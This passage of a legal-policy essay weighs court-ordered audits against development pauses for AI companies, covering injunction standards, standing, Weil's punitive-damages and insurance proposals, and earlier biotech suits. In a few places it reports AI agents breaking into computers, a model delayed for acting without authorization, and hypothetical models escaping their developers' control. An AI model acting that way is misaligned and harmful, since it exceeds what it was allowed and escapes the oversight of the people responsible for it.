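The attorney general handles almost all enforcement. The state's emergency-management agency can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly disclosure statement. The act expressly bars people injured by a model from suing under it, and Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York's does too. California also lets only its attorney general seek civil penalties, but it lets employees who handle safety risks sue over retaliation and ask for an injunction, and it doesn't expressly rule out other private suits.

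Illinois legislators kept ordinary consumer-protection and nuisance suits alongside the new audits. The act's duties add to those under other laws, and the act does not limit existing "rights or remedies." This text weighs against the claim that Illinois has now taken the matter out of judges' hands.

The bill's changes in the legislature are good evidence for Fuller's point. Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the campaign group Secure AI and the emergency-management agency all raised concerns, and lawmakers amended the bill to clarify who may audit, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. They also ruled out private suits. A single lawsuit could not have included all these parties. Daniel Didech, a state representative, said he was comfortable keeping the audits because small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already perform them, according to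 Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. But Anthropic, which the law would regulate, helped to shape it, and lawmakers delayed the audits by a year, from 2027 to 2028.

### If only one company stops

If a judge stopped OpenAI alone, its customers could switch to Google or Anthropic, and some of its researchers might follow. On this argument, the order would change which company builds the next powerful model but would not delay it much.

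On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced a self-imposed delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The passage, reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, describes a delay of six weeks or more, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

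The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Anthropic's six-week delay has very little effect on the wider race. Its December response, Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days. The effect is so small because Anthropic postponed only one stage of work on one model, while its smaller-scale research and all of its rivals' work continued. The estimate comes from a forecasting model of AI progress, and nobody can check it against experience, so the large gap between six weeks and a few days deserves more attention than the exact figure.

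If a court wants to slow AI development, a condition on every new model seems to work better than a one-time halt. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to test another of Amodei's proposals, under which companies would wait before using each new frontier model for their own AI research. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, assuming that researchers kept working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. These figures aren't directly comparable with the two-to-three-day estimate, since they concern superintelligence and a different restriction.

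The objection about rivals is strong against a pause meant to slow the whole field, but much weaker against an order about what one product does to its users. An audit that stops ChatGPT from encouraging a teenager's suicide does some good regardless of what Google releases. It would do less good if the teenager moved to a worse chatbot, but that is a reason to sue the other company as well.

The objection also applies in part to statutes. Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, so even a national pause would probably need an international agreement. Amodei disagrees and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right, an act of Congress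 has the same weakness as an injunction on a larger scale, because it would leave foreign developers free to continue.

### Letting companies choose and making them pay

Supporters of relying on damages doubt that any outsider, judge or regulator, knows enough to write good safety rules for AI in advance. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to spend money on safety whenever doing so prevents a larger expected loss, even if nobody tells it which tests to run.

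In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the threat of lawsuits with rules set in advance. He argued that which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely a suit is, and what each system costs to run.

Developers usually know best what a given precaution would cost and how well it would work, because they have the test results, the conversation records and the engineers. This usually favors damages, which let developers choose their own precautions. But a government may know more about some dangers than any company does. For example, the National Security Agency's benchmark of hacking ability is classified, and a developer can't weigh a threat that it isn't allowed to read about. For the largest risks, such as losing control of a very capable system,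 it isn't clear that anyone knows enough.

A company's limited ability to pay, however, weakens the case for relying on damages. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than $100 billion, so its shareholders have no more to lose from a $1 trillion accident than from a $100 billion one. In Noema, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so an even worse disaster would cost the company nothing more.

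Whether anyone would sue depends on the kind of harm. The Raines could use their son's saved conversations as evidence, but the victim of a fraudulent email may never learn that an AI model wrote it, let alone which one. Small harms spread over millions of people also produce few lawsuits, because no single victim loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer. Damages deter too little when those who cause harm can expect not to be sued.

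The two approaches are more evenly matched on cost. A damages system costs little until someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to examine safe products along with dangerous ones. But lawsuits over AI are expensive because they involve rival experts and large numbers of internal documents. Since only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, a regulator would have few to inspect, though checking every update to every chatbot would cost much more.

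Shavell thought lawsuits suited the typical accident, and direct rules suited activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. His companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. AI includes both types of activity. A chatbot that gives one user dangerous advice resembles an ordinary defective product, while a model that can help make a biological weapon is more like a chemical plant.

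An injunction combines features of regulation and damages. Like regulation, it applies before harm occurs, so its effect doesn't depend on whether the company could pay damages afterward. But the judge must understand the risk well enough to write the rule, and will often know less about it than the company or a specialized agency.

### Weil's price on a near miss

Weil accepts that ordinary damages fail in a catastrophe. He proposes charging companies for that risk earlier, when something smaller goes wrong. Climate law was his main field, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), and his proposal, like a carbon tax, makes a company pay for a danger it would otherwise leave to everyone else.

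In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil sees two gaps in current US law. First, victims generally have to prove negligence, which means finding something a reasonable developer would have done differently. That is hard when nobody knows how to make the system safe. Weil would instead apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it was careful, as the law already requires of people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. Second, courts can award punitive damages, extra money meant to punish or deter, only within narrow limits.

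He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that his formula is meant to make developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. Suppose a company releases an AI agent with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people, a loss of $10 trillion if each death is valued at $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company could never pay $10 trillion, so most of that $100 million doesn't affect its decisions.

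Suppose the same agent also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, perhaps by breaking into a hospital's computers and doing $5 million of damage. Ordinary compensation adds only $50,000 to the company's expected costs. To make the company bear the missing $100 million as well, a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages to the hospital's award, because the company has only a 1-in-100 chance of having to pay it. A safety measure that halved both risks would then save the company about $50 million in expected payments, so it would be worth buying at any lower price.

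The example also shows how much a court would have to know to set punitive damages. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the right punitive award is somewhere between $1 billion and $100 billion. Under Weil's approach, a judge or jury would need to estimate the size of the danger, while Florida's judge has to decide whether a danger is serious enough to justify an order.

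Existing law would not allow the award anyway. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the hospital's would be 2,000 times. Damages are appealing partly because they need no new agency, but Weil's version would need substantial changes in the law.

Companies could also learn to avoid the accident that triggers the payment without reducing the catastrophic risk. In the example, a company that trained its agent never to touch hospitals would avoid paying the whole $10 billion, even if the chance of catastrophe stayed the same. Weil conceded the problem in a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would have the formula give heavy weight to how much reducing the smaller harm also reduces the catastrophic risk. That is the right quantity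 to measure, but nobody yet knows how to measure it well.

### Insurers as inspectors

A $10 billion award deters only a company that can pay it, so Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. In a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026), he proposed that the required coverage rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer covering the imaginary agent would expect to lose about $100 million and charge at least that much. It would also want to test the agent first and could offer a lower premium to a developer that fixed the problems found in testing.

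Requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance could produce independent audits without an injunction or a safety agency. An insurer loses its own money if it misses something, while an auditor earns its fee regardless. If no insurer would cover a model, the company couldn't release it, which would have the effect of a pause. However, a legislature would first have to impose the requirement, and insurers have little history of AI accidents on which to base premiums.

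Insurance also covers losses only up to the policy's limit. An insurer that provides a company with $10 billion of cover has a strong financial reason to care about accidents costing up to $10 billion, but none to care how far the losses from a worse accident exceed that amount. Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that there might be no policy large enough.

The remaining objection to damages, and the oldest, is that money can't bring back a million people, and if civilization collapsed there might be no court to award it. Weil's article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the same fact, so the two sides disagree about whether smaller accidents will give warning first. The July break-in at Hugging Face suggests that sometimes they will. But Weil acknowledged in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly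 for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give such warnings. Liability also can't hold one developer responsible for the harm that follows when its progress pushes rivals to hurry.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would give the leading role to tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, because it makes developers pay for the harm they cause. His critics Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil has a good case for ordinary injuries, but his critics have the stronger one for a disaster that comes without warning. A plaintiff asking a judge to act before harm occurs can use their argument.

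### Where the three positions part

Plaintiffs who want a judge to act before the worst harm has happened must show that they can already meet the legal test for an injunction. If they can't, legislatures should deal with forecasts of catastrophe, and courts will mostly handle injuries that have already occurred. Lawsuits over drugs, medical devices and cars are relevant because they show whether judges have ordered testing or stopped sales, or have left those decisions to agencies and awarded damages.

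Fuller and Horowitz would expect judges to do badly at technical safety even with expert help, and judges' past record can support or undermine that prediction. A good order also has to keep working when a company changes its software every few weeks, so it matters a great deal whether court supervision of software has worked before. Free-speech law, federal preemption or the limits of a state's territory may also block a judge who is ready to act. The same obstacles could block a state's safety statute, and some of them could block a damages award.

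## Can a plaintiff win an injunction before the harm happens?

A judge can order a company to stop something before it hurts anyone, but the plaintiff has to show more than a possibility of serious harm. How much more depends partly on the court. Federal courts apply stricter tests and usually give a state no special treatment, and OpenAI spent the summer of 2026 trying to keep Florida's case there.

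### What federal courts require

After a trial, a federal judge decides on a permanent injunction under a test from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose text WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes. The plaintiff must show that:

1. it has suffered an irreparable injury, meaning one that money can't put right;
2. damages and other ordinary remedies would not be enough;
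3. the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction;
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

A jury found that eBay had infringed MercExchange's patent on an online marketplace, but the trial judge refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange had been willing to license the patent. The appeals court reversed, applying a general rule that patent holders who win should get an injunction. The Supreme Court found both approaches too rigid and told the trial judge to apply all four parts of the injunction test to the facts. So even if a jury found ChatGPT defective, a federal judge could still decide that damages were enough.

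Four of the justices added that when a patented invention is a small part of a product, the threat of shutting down the whole product gives the patent's owner too much bargaining power. An AI company would make a similar argument against an order that halts an entire model because of one kind of bad reply.

The standard for an injunction before trial comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups had sued the Navy, saying that the sonar it used in training off Southern California injured whales and dolphins. They argued that the Navy should first have written an environmental impact statement, a full study that federal law requires for major federal projects with significant effects. The trial judge banned the sonar and then, after an appeals court called the ban too broad, replaced it with six restrictions. The Navy challenged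 two of them, which required ships to turn off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to cut its power by 75 percent in certain water conditions.

The Supreme Court threw out both. It held that a plaintiff must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of fairness between the parties and the public interest favor an injunction. The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm because the plaintiffs had a strong case, a standard Chief Justice John Roberts called too lenient.

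The requirement that harm be "likely" is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to stop AI development because it might end in catastrophe. Courts haven't tied the word to a percentage. But a preliminary injunction guards only against harm that may happen before the case ends, and Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly has no time frame.

Another passage helps plaintiffs somewhat. Roberts thought it relevant that the Navy wasn't starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects," since it had used sonar in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury. A newly trained model is much closer to that kind of new activity. But Roberts was discussing a statute that requires agencies to study harm in advance, and no federal statute requires that for AI models.

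OpenAI could use what Roberts wrote about voluntary measures. The trial judge had noted that the Navy took protective measures in the past without sacrificing its training goals. "Apparently no good deed goes unpunished," Roberts replied. The appeals court had reasoned that requiring the Navy to turn off its sonar would burden it little because it often did so by choice, but Roberts accepted the Navy's evidence that its ships had done this only when it made no tactical difference. Florida can point out that OpenAI paused frontier training in September without closing ChatGPT. By Roberts's reasoning, that pause is weak evidence of how much a court-ordered one would burden the company, because OpenAI chose when it began and ended.

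The Navy also won because senior officers testified that the restrictions would ruin realistic training, and the Court deferred to their judgment. AI companies are not the armed forces, but if federal officials swore that a pause would endanger national security, a federal judge would have to take that seriously.

Roberts's comments on the remedy support ordering an audit rather than a pause. He wrote that the environmental groups' real claim was to a study, so a court could order the study without stopping the training. A judge could follow that reasoning and have outsiders test a model while the company keeps working on the next one. But the environmental groups had a statute that called for a study, whereas no federal law requires an AI developer to commission an audit.

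Government agencies have to meet the same standard unless Congress clearly provides another. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the National Labor Relations Board wanted an injunction against Starbucks while the Board's own proceedings over an alleged unfair labor practice continued. The lower courts had asked little more than whether the Board's theory was "substantial and not frivolous." Eight justices held that the Board had to meet the full *Winter* test, as Mann explained in *Justices side with Starbucks in union organizing dispute*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the lower court should reconsider the case, but objected that Congress had meant the expert agency to make the main decisions.

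*Starbucks* concerns the powers of federal courts, so a state judge applying state law does not have to follow it. If OpenAI had kept the Florida case in federal court, the state would probably have had to meet the full *Winter* test.

### What Florida and California require

Florida courts ordinarily apply a four-part test similar to the one in *Winter*. The plaintiff must show a substantial likelihood of success, that the harm would be irreparable, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that the order would serve the public interest.

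The state has advantages over a private plaintiff. Florida appeals courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government uses its police power, the general authority to protect public health and safety. One did so for a county in *Ware v. Polk County* (2005). The Florida Attorney General also relies on section 501.207(3) of the state's consumer-protection statute, which lets a judge put reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future activities and appoint a magistrate, who could do much of what the special master did in the Wren example.

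To win the motion, Florida still has to show that OpenAI probably broke the law. The order also has to fit the violation. If OpenAI misled parents by calling ChatGPT safe, the natural order is to stop making that claim. Florida needs a further argument to justify halting the next model because of a misleading claim about the current ChatGPT.

Before granting a preliminary injunction, California judges consider whether the plaintiff would suffer more from a refusal than the defendant would from an order, and whether there is a reasonable probability that the plaintiff will win, according to the Supreme Court of California. They weigh the two on a sliding scale, so a plaintiff with a very strong case needs to show less harm. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg supported a similar approach for federal courts in her dissent in *Winter*. The four nonprofits suing in San Francisco will face the California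 test if they ask for an order before trial.

A government that sues in California gets a head start. The rule comes from the Supreme Court of California's *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), in which a county wanted to stop a hazardous-waste company from violating its zoning ordinance. The test has three steps:

1. If the law specifically provides for injunctions and the government will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.
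2. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.
3. If it does, the judge compares the actual harms on both sides and considers again how strong the government's case is.

California's Unfair Competition Law specifically provides for injunctions, so the state's attorney general or a district attorney could use this test against an AI company. A developer could easily show grave harm from an order to stop training but would struggle to do so for an order to pay for an outside test, so the presumption would probably survive in that case.

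Judges examine an order more closely when it compels an act that changes the existing situation, as an audit would. A later California ruling also applied the presumption to such orders, according to the law firm Severson. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires action, but not one that only forbids something. OpenAI could therefore delay a compulsory audit by appealing, but would have to obey a ban during the appeal unless a court suspended it.

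Californian plaintiffs might also argue that not knowing what a model can do is a harm. In a 2023 case, a utility district had approved a pipeline project without the preliminary review required by the state's environmental law. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the appeals court found that skipping the review harmed the public's interest in informed decisions. But the court did not treat missing information as automatically sufficient, and wanted the trial judge to consider the actual effects, including possible environmental damage. The argument is also weaker for AI because no California law requires the audit that the developer failed to commission.

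### Standing in federal and state court

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably relieve. For an injunction, the plaintiff must also be likely to suffer an injury in the future. In *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a man during a traffic stop, but the Supreme Court would not let him seek an injunction against chokeholds because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again. The Raines would have similar trouble getting a federal judge to order quarterly audits. An audit cannot undo their son's death, and they would need to show that ChatGPT was likely to injure them again.

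Nonprofits used to have a way around the problem. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a fair-housing group sue a landlord that had lied to its staff about which apartments were available, because the lies interfered with the group's housing counseling. Lower courts then let many other groups sue on the ground that a defendant's conduct had made them divert staff and money from other work.

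On June 13, 2024, the Court narrowed that route in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Medical groups challenging the FDA's rules on the abortion pill mifepristone said the rules had led them to spend money on studies and public education. The Court unanimously held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what a defendant does. It described *Havens* as an unusual case in which the defendant had directly disrupted a housing group's existing services. A nonprofit that has spent its time warning people about AI resembles the medical groups much more than the housing group. It would have a better claim to standing if, for example, an AI agent had broken into its computers.

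California's Supreme Court had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). A doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, alleging that it punished doctors for referring patients to out-of-network providers. The association's staff had spent at least 200 hours investigating the practice and advising doctors. The court accepted the value of that time as the loss of money or property that the state's Unfair Competition Law requires.

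The *Aetna* court required that the organization have been pursuing a genuine mission before the dispute, and it can't count time spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it. The four nonprofits' claim about diverted resources, which Swenson reported, fits this rule as stated. The companies will presumably ask for time records and look at when each group started working on AI.

The difference between the two rules gives nonprofits a strong reason to sue in California state court. If the companies moved the case to federal court and then persuaded the judge that the nonprofits lacked federal standing, the judge would have to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it.

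State attorneys general can avoid most of these obstacles. Florida's statute authorizes its attorney general to sue, so the state doesn't have to claim an injury such as lost staff time.

### A formula for deciding before the facts are in

A judge who rules before trial can make two mistakes. One is to refuse an order to a plaintiff who later wins, and the other is to grant it against a defendant who later wins. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a distributor of surgical staplers wanted the manufacturer to keep supplying it while they fought over their contract. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, turned the choice between these mistakes into a formula. The judge should grant the injunction if

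P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

Here P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and H(defendant) is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Each side of the formula is the expected harm from one of these mistakes. Posner offered the formula as an aid to thinking rather than a new legal standard, and a dissenting judge objected even to that use.

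Suppose that, in the Wren case, keeping minors off the chatbot for a year would prevent $6 million of harm to teenagers and cost the company $10 million in profits it could never recover. If the state has a 70 percent chance of winning, a wrongful refusal has an expected cost of 0.7 × $6 million, or $4.2 million. A wrongful order has an expected cost of 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million, so the judge should bar minors. If the state's chance of winning is 60 percent, the figures become $3.6 million and $4 million, and the judge should refuse the injunction.

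Experts would disagree about the $6 million, but they could base their estimates on Wren's known number of teenage users, hospital records of self-harm, and the company's profit figures. An expert whose estimate was wrong by a factor of a hundred would lose credibility on the witness stand.

No such check exists for a catastrophe. Suppose a plaintiff with a 20 percent chance of winning wants to stop a company from developing its next model while the case is pending. The model might cause a $10 trillion disaster during that time. A pause would cost the company $2 billion and prevent all of the expected damage, while an audit would cost $20 million and prevent a tenth of it.

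| Chance of disaster during the case | Expected cost of wrongly refusing a pause | Pause? | Expected cost of wrongly refusing an audit | Audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $20 billion | Grant | $2 billion | Grant |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 billion | Grant | $200 million | Grant |
| 1 in 10,000 | $200 million | Refuse | $20 million | Grant |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20 million | Refuse | $2 million | Refuse |

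The expected cost of wrongly granting the order is $1.6 billion for the pause and $16 million for the audit. The pause is therefore justified if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,250, and the audit if it is above 1 in 12,500. There is no record of past AI catastrophes that would help anyone tell these two probabilities apart. Two honest experts could give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, and the outcome would depend on which one the judge believed.

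A plaintiff could make up for a weak legal case by alleging a bigger disaster. If the alleged harm is $1,000 trillion, the judge should grant the pause on a risk of 1 in 100,000, even though the plaintiff will probably lose at trial. The defendant can respond in the same way, by claiming that its next model has a small chance of curing cancer and that each month of delay therefore means thousands more deaths in expectation. Opponents of a particle collider once made a similar argument to a judge about the end of the Earth.

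*Winter* prevents much of this in federal court. The plaintiff has to show that irreparable harm is likely before the court will give much weight to its size, and a 1-in-1,000 chance is not likely. But a federal judge would also refuse some worthwhile orders, including an inexpensive audit that slightly lowers the chance of something terrible. Such an order would be easier to get under California's sliding scale, though a judge there would still want evidence for the estimated probability.

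### Proving that the order would prevent the harm

Suppose a plaintiff wants a pause because a future model may escape its developer's control. The plaintiff has to show that the company will build such a model before the case ends, that the model will escape, that it will then do serious damage, and that no rival's model would have done the same damage anyway. If each of these four steps had a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent.

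Plaintiffs can shorten the sequence by relying on harm that has already happened. OpenAI's agents have broken into other people's computers, so further break-ins may well be likely enough for *Winter*. But a judge could address that risk by ordering the company to test its agents in a sealed environment, which is far less drastic than stopping development. Roberts also criticized the trial judge for not asking how much harm remained likely once the Navy had accepted the other four restrictions. A judge in an AI case should likewise ask how much risk remains with the safeguards the company has already adopted.

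To get a court to order an audit of ChatGPT, the plaintiff has to show that a test would probably find a dangerous fault and that the company would fix it. If internal records show that OpenAI skipped a test before releasing GPT-4o, and that the test would have caught the replies in Florida's complaint, causation becomes an ordinary factual dispute. Causation is harder to prove in individual cases, where OpenAI can argue that the user would have come to harm without the chatbot.

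Elon Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company showed the danger of relying on public statements. Musk and two other plaintiffs asked a federal court to bar the company from various business activities, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. One claim depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. The judge called that question a "toss-up," which was not enough to show a likelihood of success, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also criticized Musk's evidence, some of which was hearsay or media reports, according to Local News Matters.

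Florida and the nonprofits can avoid the hearsay problem by submitting the recording, transcript or company document itself rather than a news story about it. A court can generally admit a party's own statements against it, and Altman's statements as chief executive should count as OpenAI's.

Such statements differ in how much they prove. OpenAI's explanation in September for delaying GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than Altman's 2015 forecast about the end of the world, because it concerns one model and its specific tendency to act without authorization. But it also shows that the company delayed the model voluntarily, which makes a court order look less necessary.

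The leaders' warnings are relevant to how serious the harm might be and where the public interest lies, but they also don't prove that anyone broke the law. They help show that OpenAI deceived Florida's consumers mainly if the company was telling parents something more reassuring than its executives believed.

Gonzalez Rogers did offer Musk a quick trial on the trust claim because of the public interest, and a trial took place in spring 2026. A judge who found Florida's evidence worrying but incomplete could also offer a quick trial. But even if it took only a year, which is fast for a lawsuit of this size, the company may release several models in that time.

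### The wording and the bond

Even a judge willing to grant an injunction may struggle to write one specific enough to enforce. In 2018, the federal appeals court that covers Florida threw out a Federal Trade Commission order against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had let patients' data leak. The order required a "reasonably designed" data-security program, with outside assessments, but did not name any practice that the laboratory had to adopt or stop. The court held that a judge could not fairly punish anyone for failing to meet so vague a standard. An order requiring "independent guardrails" would be open to the same objection, although the ruling doesn't bind Florida's state courts.

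A judge could define a pause precisely by forbidding any training run above a stated number of computing operations, a limit that an outsider could check. But companies can also make models more capable without using more computation, so the order might stop harmless work and miss dangerous work. The nonprofits' cap on capability would limit the right thing but would be much harder to enforce.

An audit order can state exactly who must do what. It might give OpenAI 30 days to hire a tester from a judge-approved list, specify what access the tester gets, and set a date for the report. The judge could use OpenAI's public safety claims as the standard, writing them into the order and having the tester check whether they are true. Checking those claims would suit Florida's deception claim particularly well, since the result would help the judge decide whether the company misled anyone.

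A plaintiff may be able to get a model tested without an injunction. During discovery, federal and Florida rules let each side ask to inspect, test or sample things the other side controls. A court might decide that these rules cover access to a model. The results could stay confidential, though, and the company could keep releasing models while the testing went on.

A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction generally has to post security, usually a bond. Florida's rules let a judge excuse the state from this, and California exempts public bodies, but the nonprofits have no such exemption. A wrongly restrained company can usually recover no more than the amount of the bond, so it has good reason to ask for a large one. If a judge required a $2 billion bond for a pause and a bonding company charged 1 percent a year, the nonprofits would owe $20 million a year. At the same rate, a bond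 covering the $20 million audit would cost $200,000 a year. Federal judges often set a token bond in environmental suits, but a nonprofit can't count on that when the defendant is losing billions. A permanent injunction requires no bond, which is one reason to wait for trial.

An independent audit is therefore much easier to win than a development pause. It costs the company less, requires the plaintiff to prove fewer steps, and lets the company keep working even if the judge is wrong. The best-placed plaintiff is an attorney general in state court who can prove that a company misrepresented the safety of a product already on sale. A nonprofit trying to stop future models over a catastrophe that has never happened is in the weakest position, even in California, where it may have standing to sue.

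## Earlier requests to stop a new technology before its release

Before AI, people asked American judges to stop other technologies over harm that nobody had yet seen. Lawsuits in the 1980s targeted engineered bacteria, and lawsuits in the 2000s targeted engineered alfalfa and a particle collider that plaintiffs feared might destroy the Earth. Judges delayed the bacteria and the alfalfa, but none weighed the evidence in the collider suit, which alleged by far the largest harm.

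All three sets of plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the source of the impact-statement requirement in the Navy sonar case. The requirement applies only to a "major Federal action." An agency that isn't sure whether its action qualifies can first write a shorter environmental assessment, with enough evidence to settle the question. NEPA doesn't dictate the agency's final decision, so an agency that has properly studied a danger may go ahead anyway.

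### Bacteria on a potato field

In 1982 Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, discovered that removing one gene from a common bacterium stopped it from helping ice form on plants, according to The Scientist's *Release Also Frees Scientist*. Crops covered in the altered bacteria might survive a frost. Frost cost American farmers $1 billion to $3 billion a year (Pendorf, 1985, *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms*). Lindow wanted to try the bacteria on potatoes in northern California.

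The university received research money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so it needed the agency's permission. NIH had banned outdoor releases of engineered organisms until 1978. Its only impact statement on genetic engineering, from 1977, relied on keeping the organisms out of the environment, so it did not apply to a plan to spread them on a field. NIH still approved Lindow's test.

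In September 1983, three environmental groups and two individuals sued for an order stopping Lindow's test and every other outdoor release that NIH might approve. The plaintiffs included the Foundation on Economic Trends and its head, the activist Jeremy Rifkin.

NIH had very little environmental analysis to show the judge. *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria* (Kimball, 1985) found that NIH's whole discussion of whether the bacteria might spread was one sentence in a committee's minutes. The committee thought that insects or wind might carry a few bacteria to nearby sites, where they would struggle to survive. NIH's director then declared that the test posed no significant risk, and nobody wrote an environmental assessment.

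Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped the test in May 1984, about a week before it was due to begin. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, he wrote that the court had no "desire, authority, or competence" to speculate about the hazards of genetic engineering. He only had to decide whether NIH should have written an impact statement.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (February 1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on Lindow's test, which would last until NIH completed a proper assessment. The court overturned the ban on approving any other outdoor release, which it considered too broad, but warned that it would support another injunction if NIH failed to assess a later experiment properly. It also suggested that NIH consider a general study of outdoor releases, but did not order one.

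The university had argued that similar bacteria already lived in nature. Kimball explains that the court rejected this argument because the experiment was based on the assumption that the altered bacteria would be more stable and competitive than the existing ones. An AI developer could face the same problem if it told a judge that its new model was too similar to the old one to need fresh tests, but told customers that the new one was far more capable.

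The appeals judges quoted a congressional report that called such releases a "low probability, high consequence risk." The plaintiffs won by showing that the agency hadn't properly considered the risk, so the judges never had to estimate its probability. Estimating that probability is a major difficulty in a request to pause AI.

Lindow planted his potatoes on April 29, 1987, nearly three years after Sirica's order. The order, other lawsuits, local opposition and a new review by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) all delayed the first outdoor tests.

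Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company that had worked with Lindow, released its own version of the bacteria five days before he did. It sprayed about 2,400 strawberry plants near Brentwood, California, even though vandals had uprooted most of them. Marchant (1988), in *Modified Rules for Modified Bugs*, points out that NIH's rules bound only institutions that took its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, a federal judge refused in June 1985 to stop NIH from approving private firms' releases, and held that the agency could review the firms' proposals but didn't have to.

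The company did need a permit from the EPA under the pesticide laws, and EPA (1985) announced that it had granted one that November. Rifkin's foundation sued again, and in March 1986 the judge ruled that the permit complied with the pesticide statute (Environmental Law Reporter, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, 1986). Days before the ruling, news had come out that the company had illegally tested the bacteria on the roof of its headquarters. An auditor who visited the building might have discovered this test, which a lawsuit over the agency's paperwork was unlikely to uncover.

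The day before the strawberry test, a California judge refused to stop it, finding "no credible evidence" that it could do any harm, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Testing the Future*. Marchant called the test an apparent scientific success, though the delays had endangered the whole project. That August, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that gene-splicing posed no "unique hazards," though some ecologists disagreed. The delay prevented no known harm, but in 1984 one sentence in a committee's minutes was a poor reason to expect the test to be harmless.

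### Alfalfa, and the case for a partial release

Monsanto and Forage Genetics engineered alfalfa to survive the weedkiller Roundup. In 2004 they asked the Agriculture Department to stop regulating the crop, and in 2005 the department did so without writing an environmental impact statement. Geertson Seed Farms, other conventional growers and environmental groups sued in 2006. Bees carry alfalfa pollen from field to field, and the growers feared that the engineered gene would get into their crops and drive away customers who didn't want it.

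The trial judge, Charles Breyer, held that the department should have written the statement, and he canceled its decision to deregulate the crop. In 2007 he also issued a nationwide injunction that barred almost all new planting. It stopped the department from allowing even limited planting until it finished the statement. Breyer rejected the department's proposed compromise, which would have let farmers plant under conditions such as a minimum distance from conventional seed fields.

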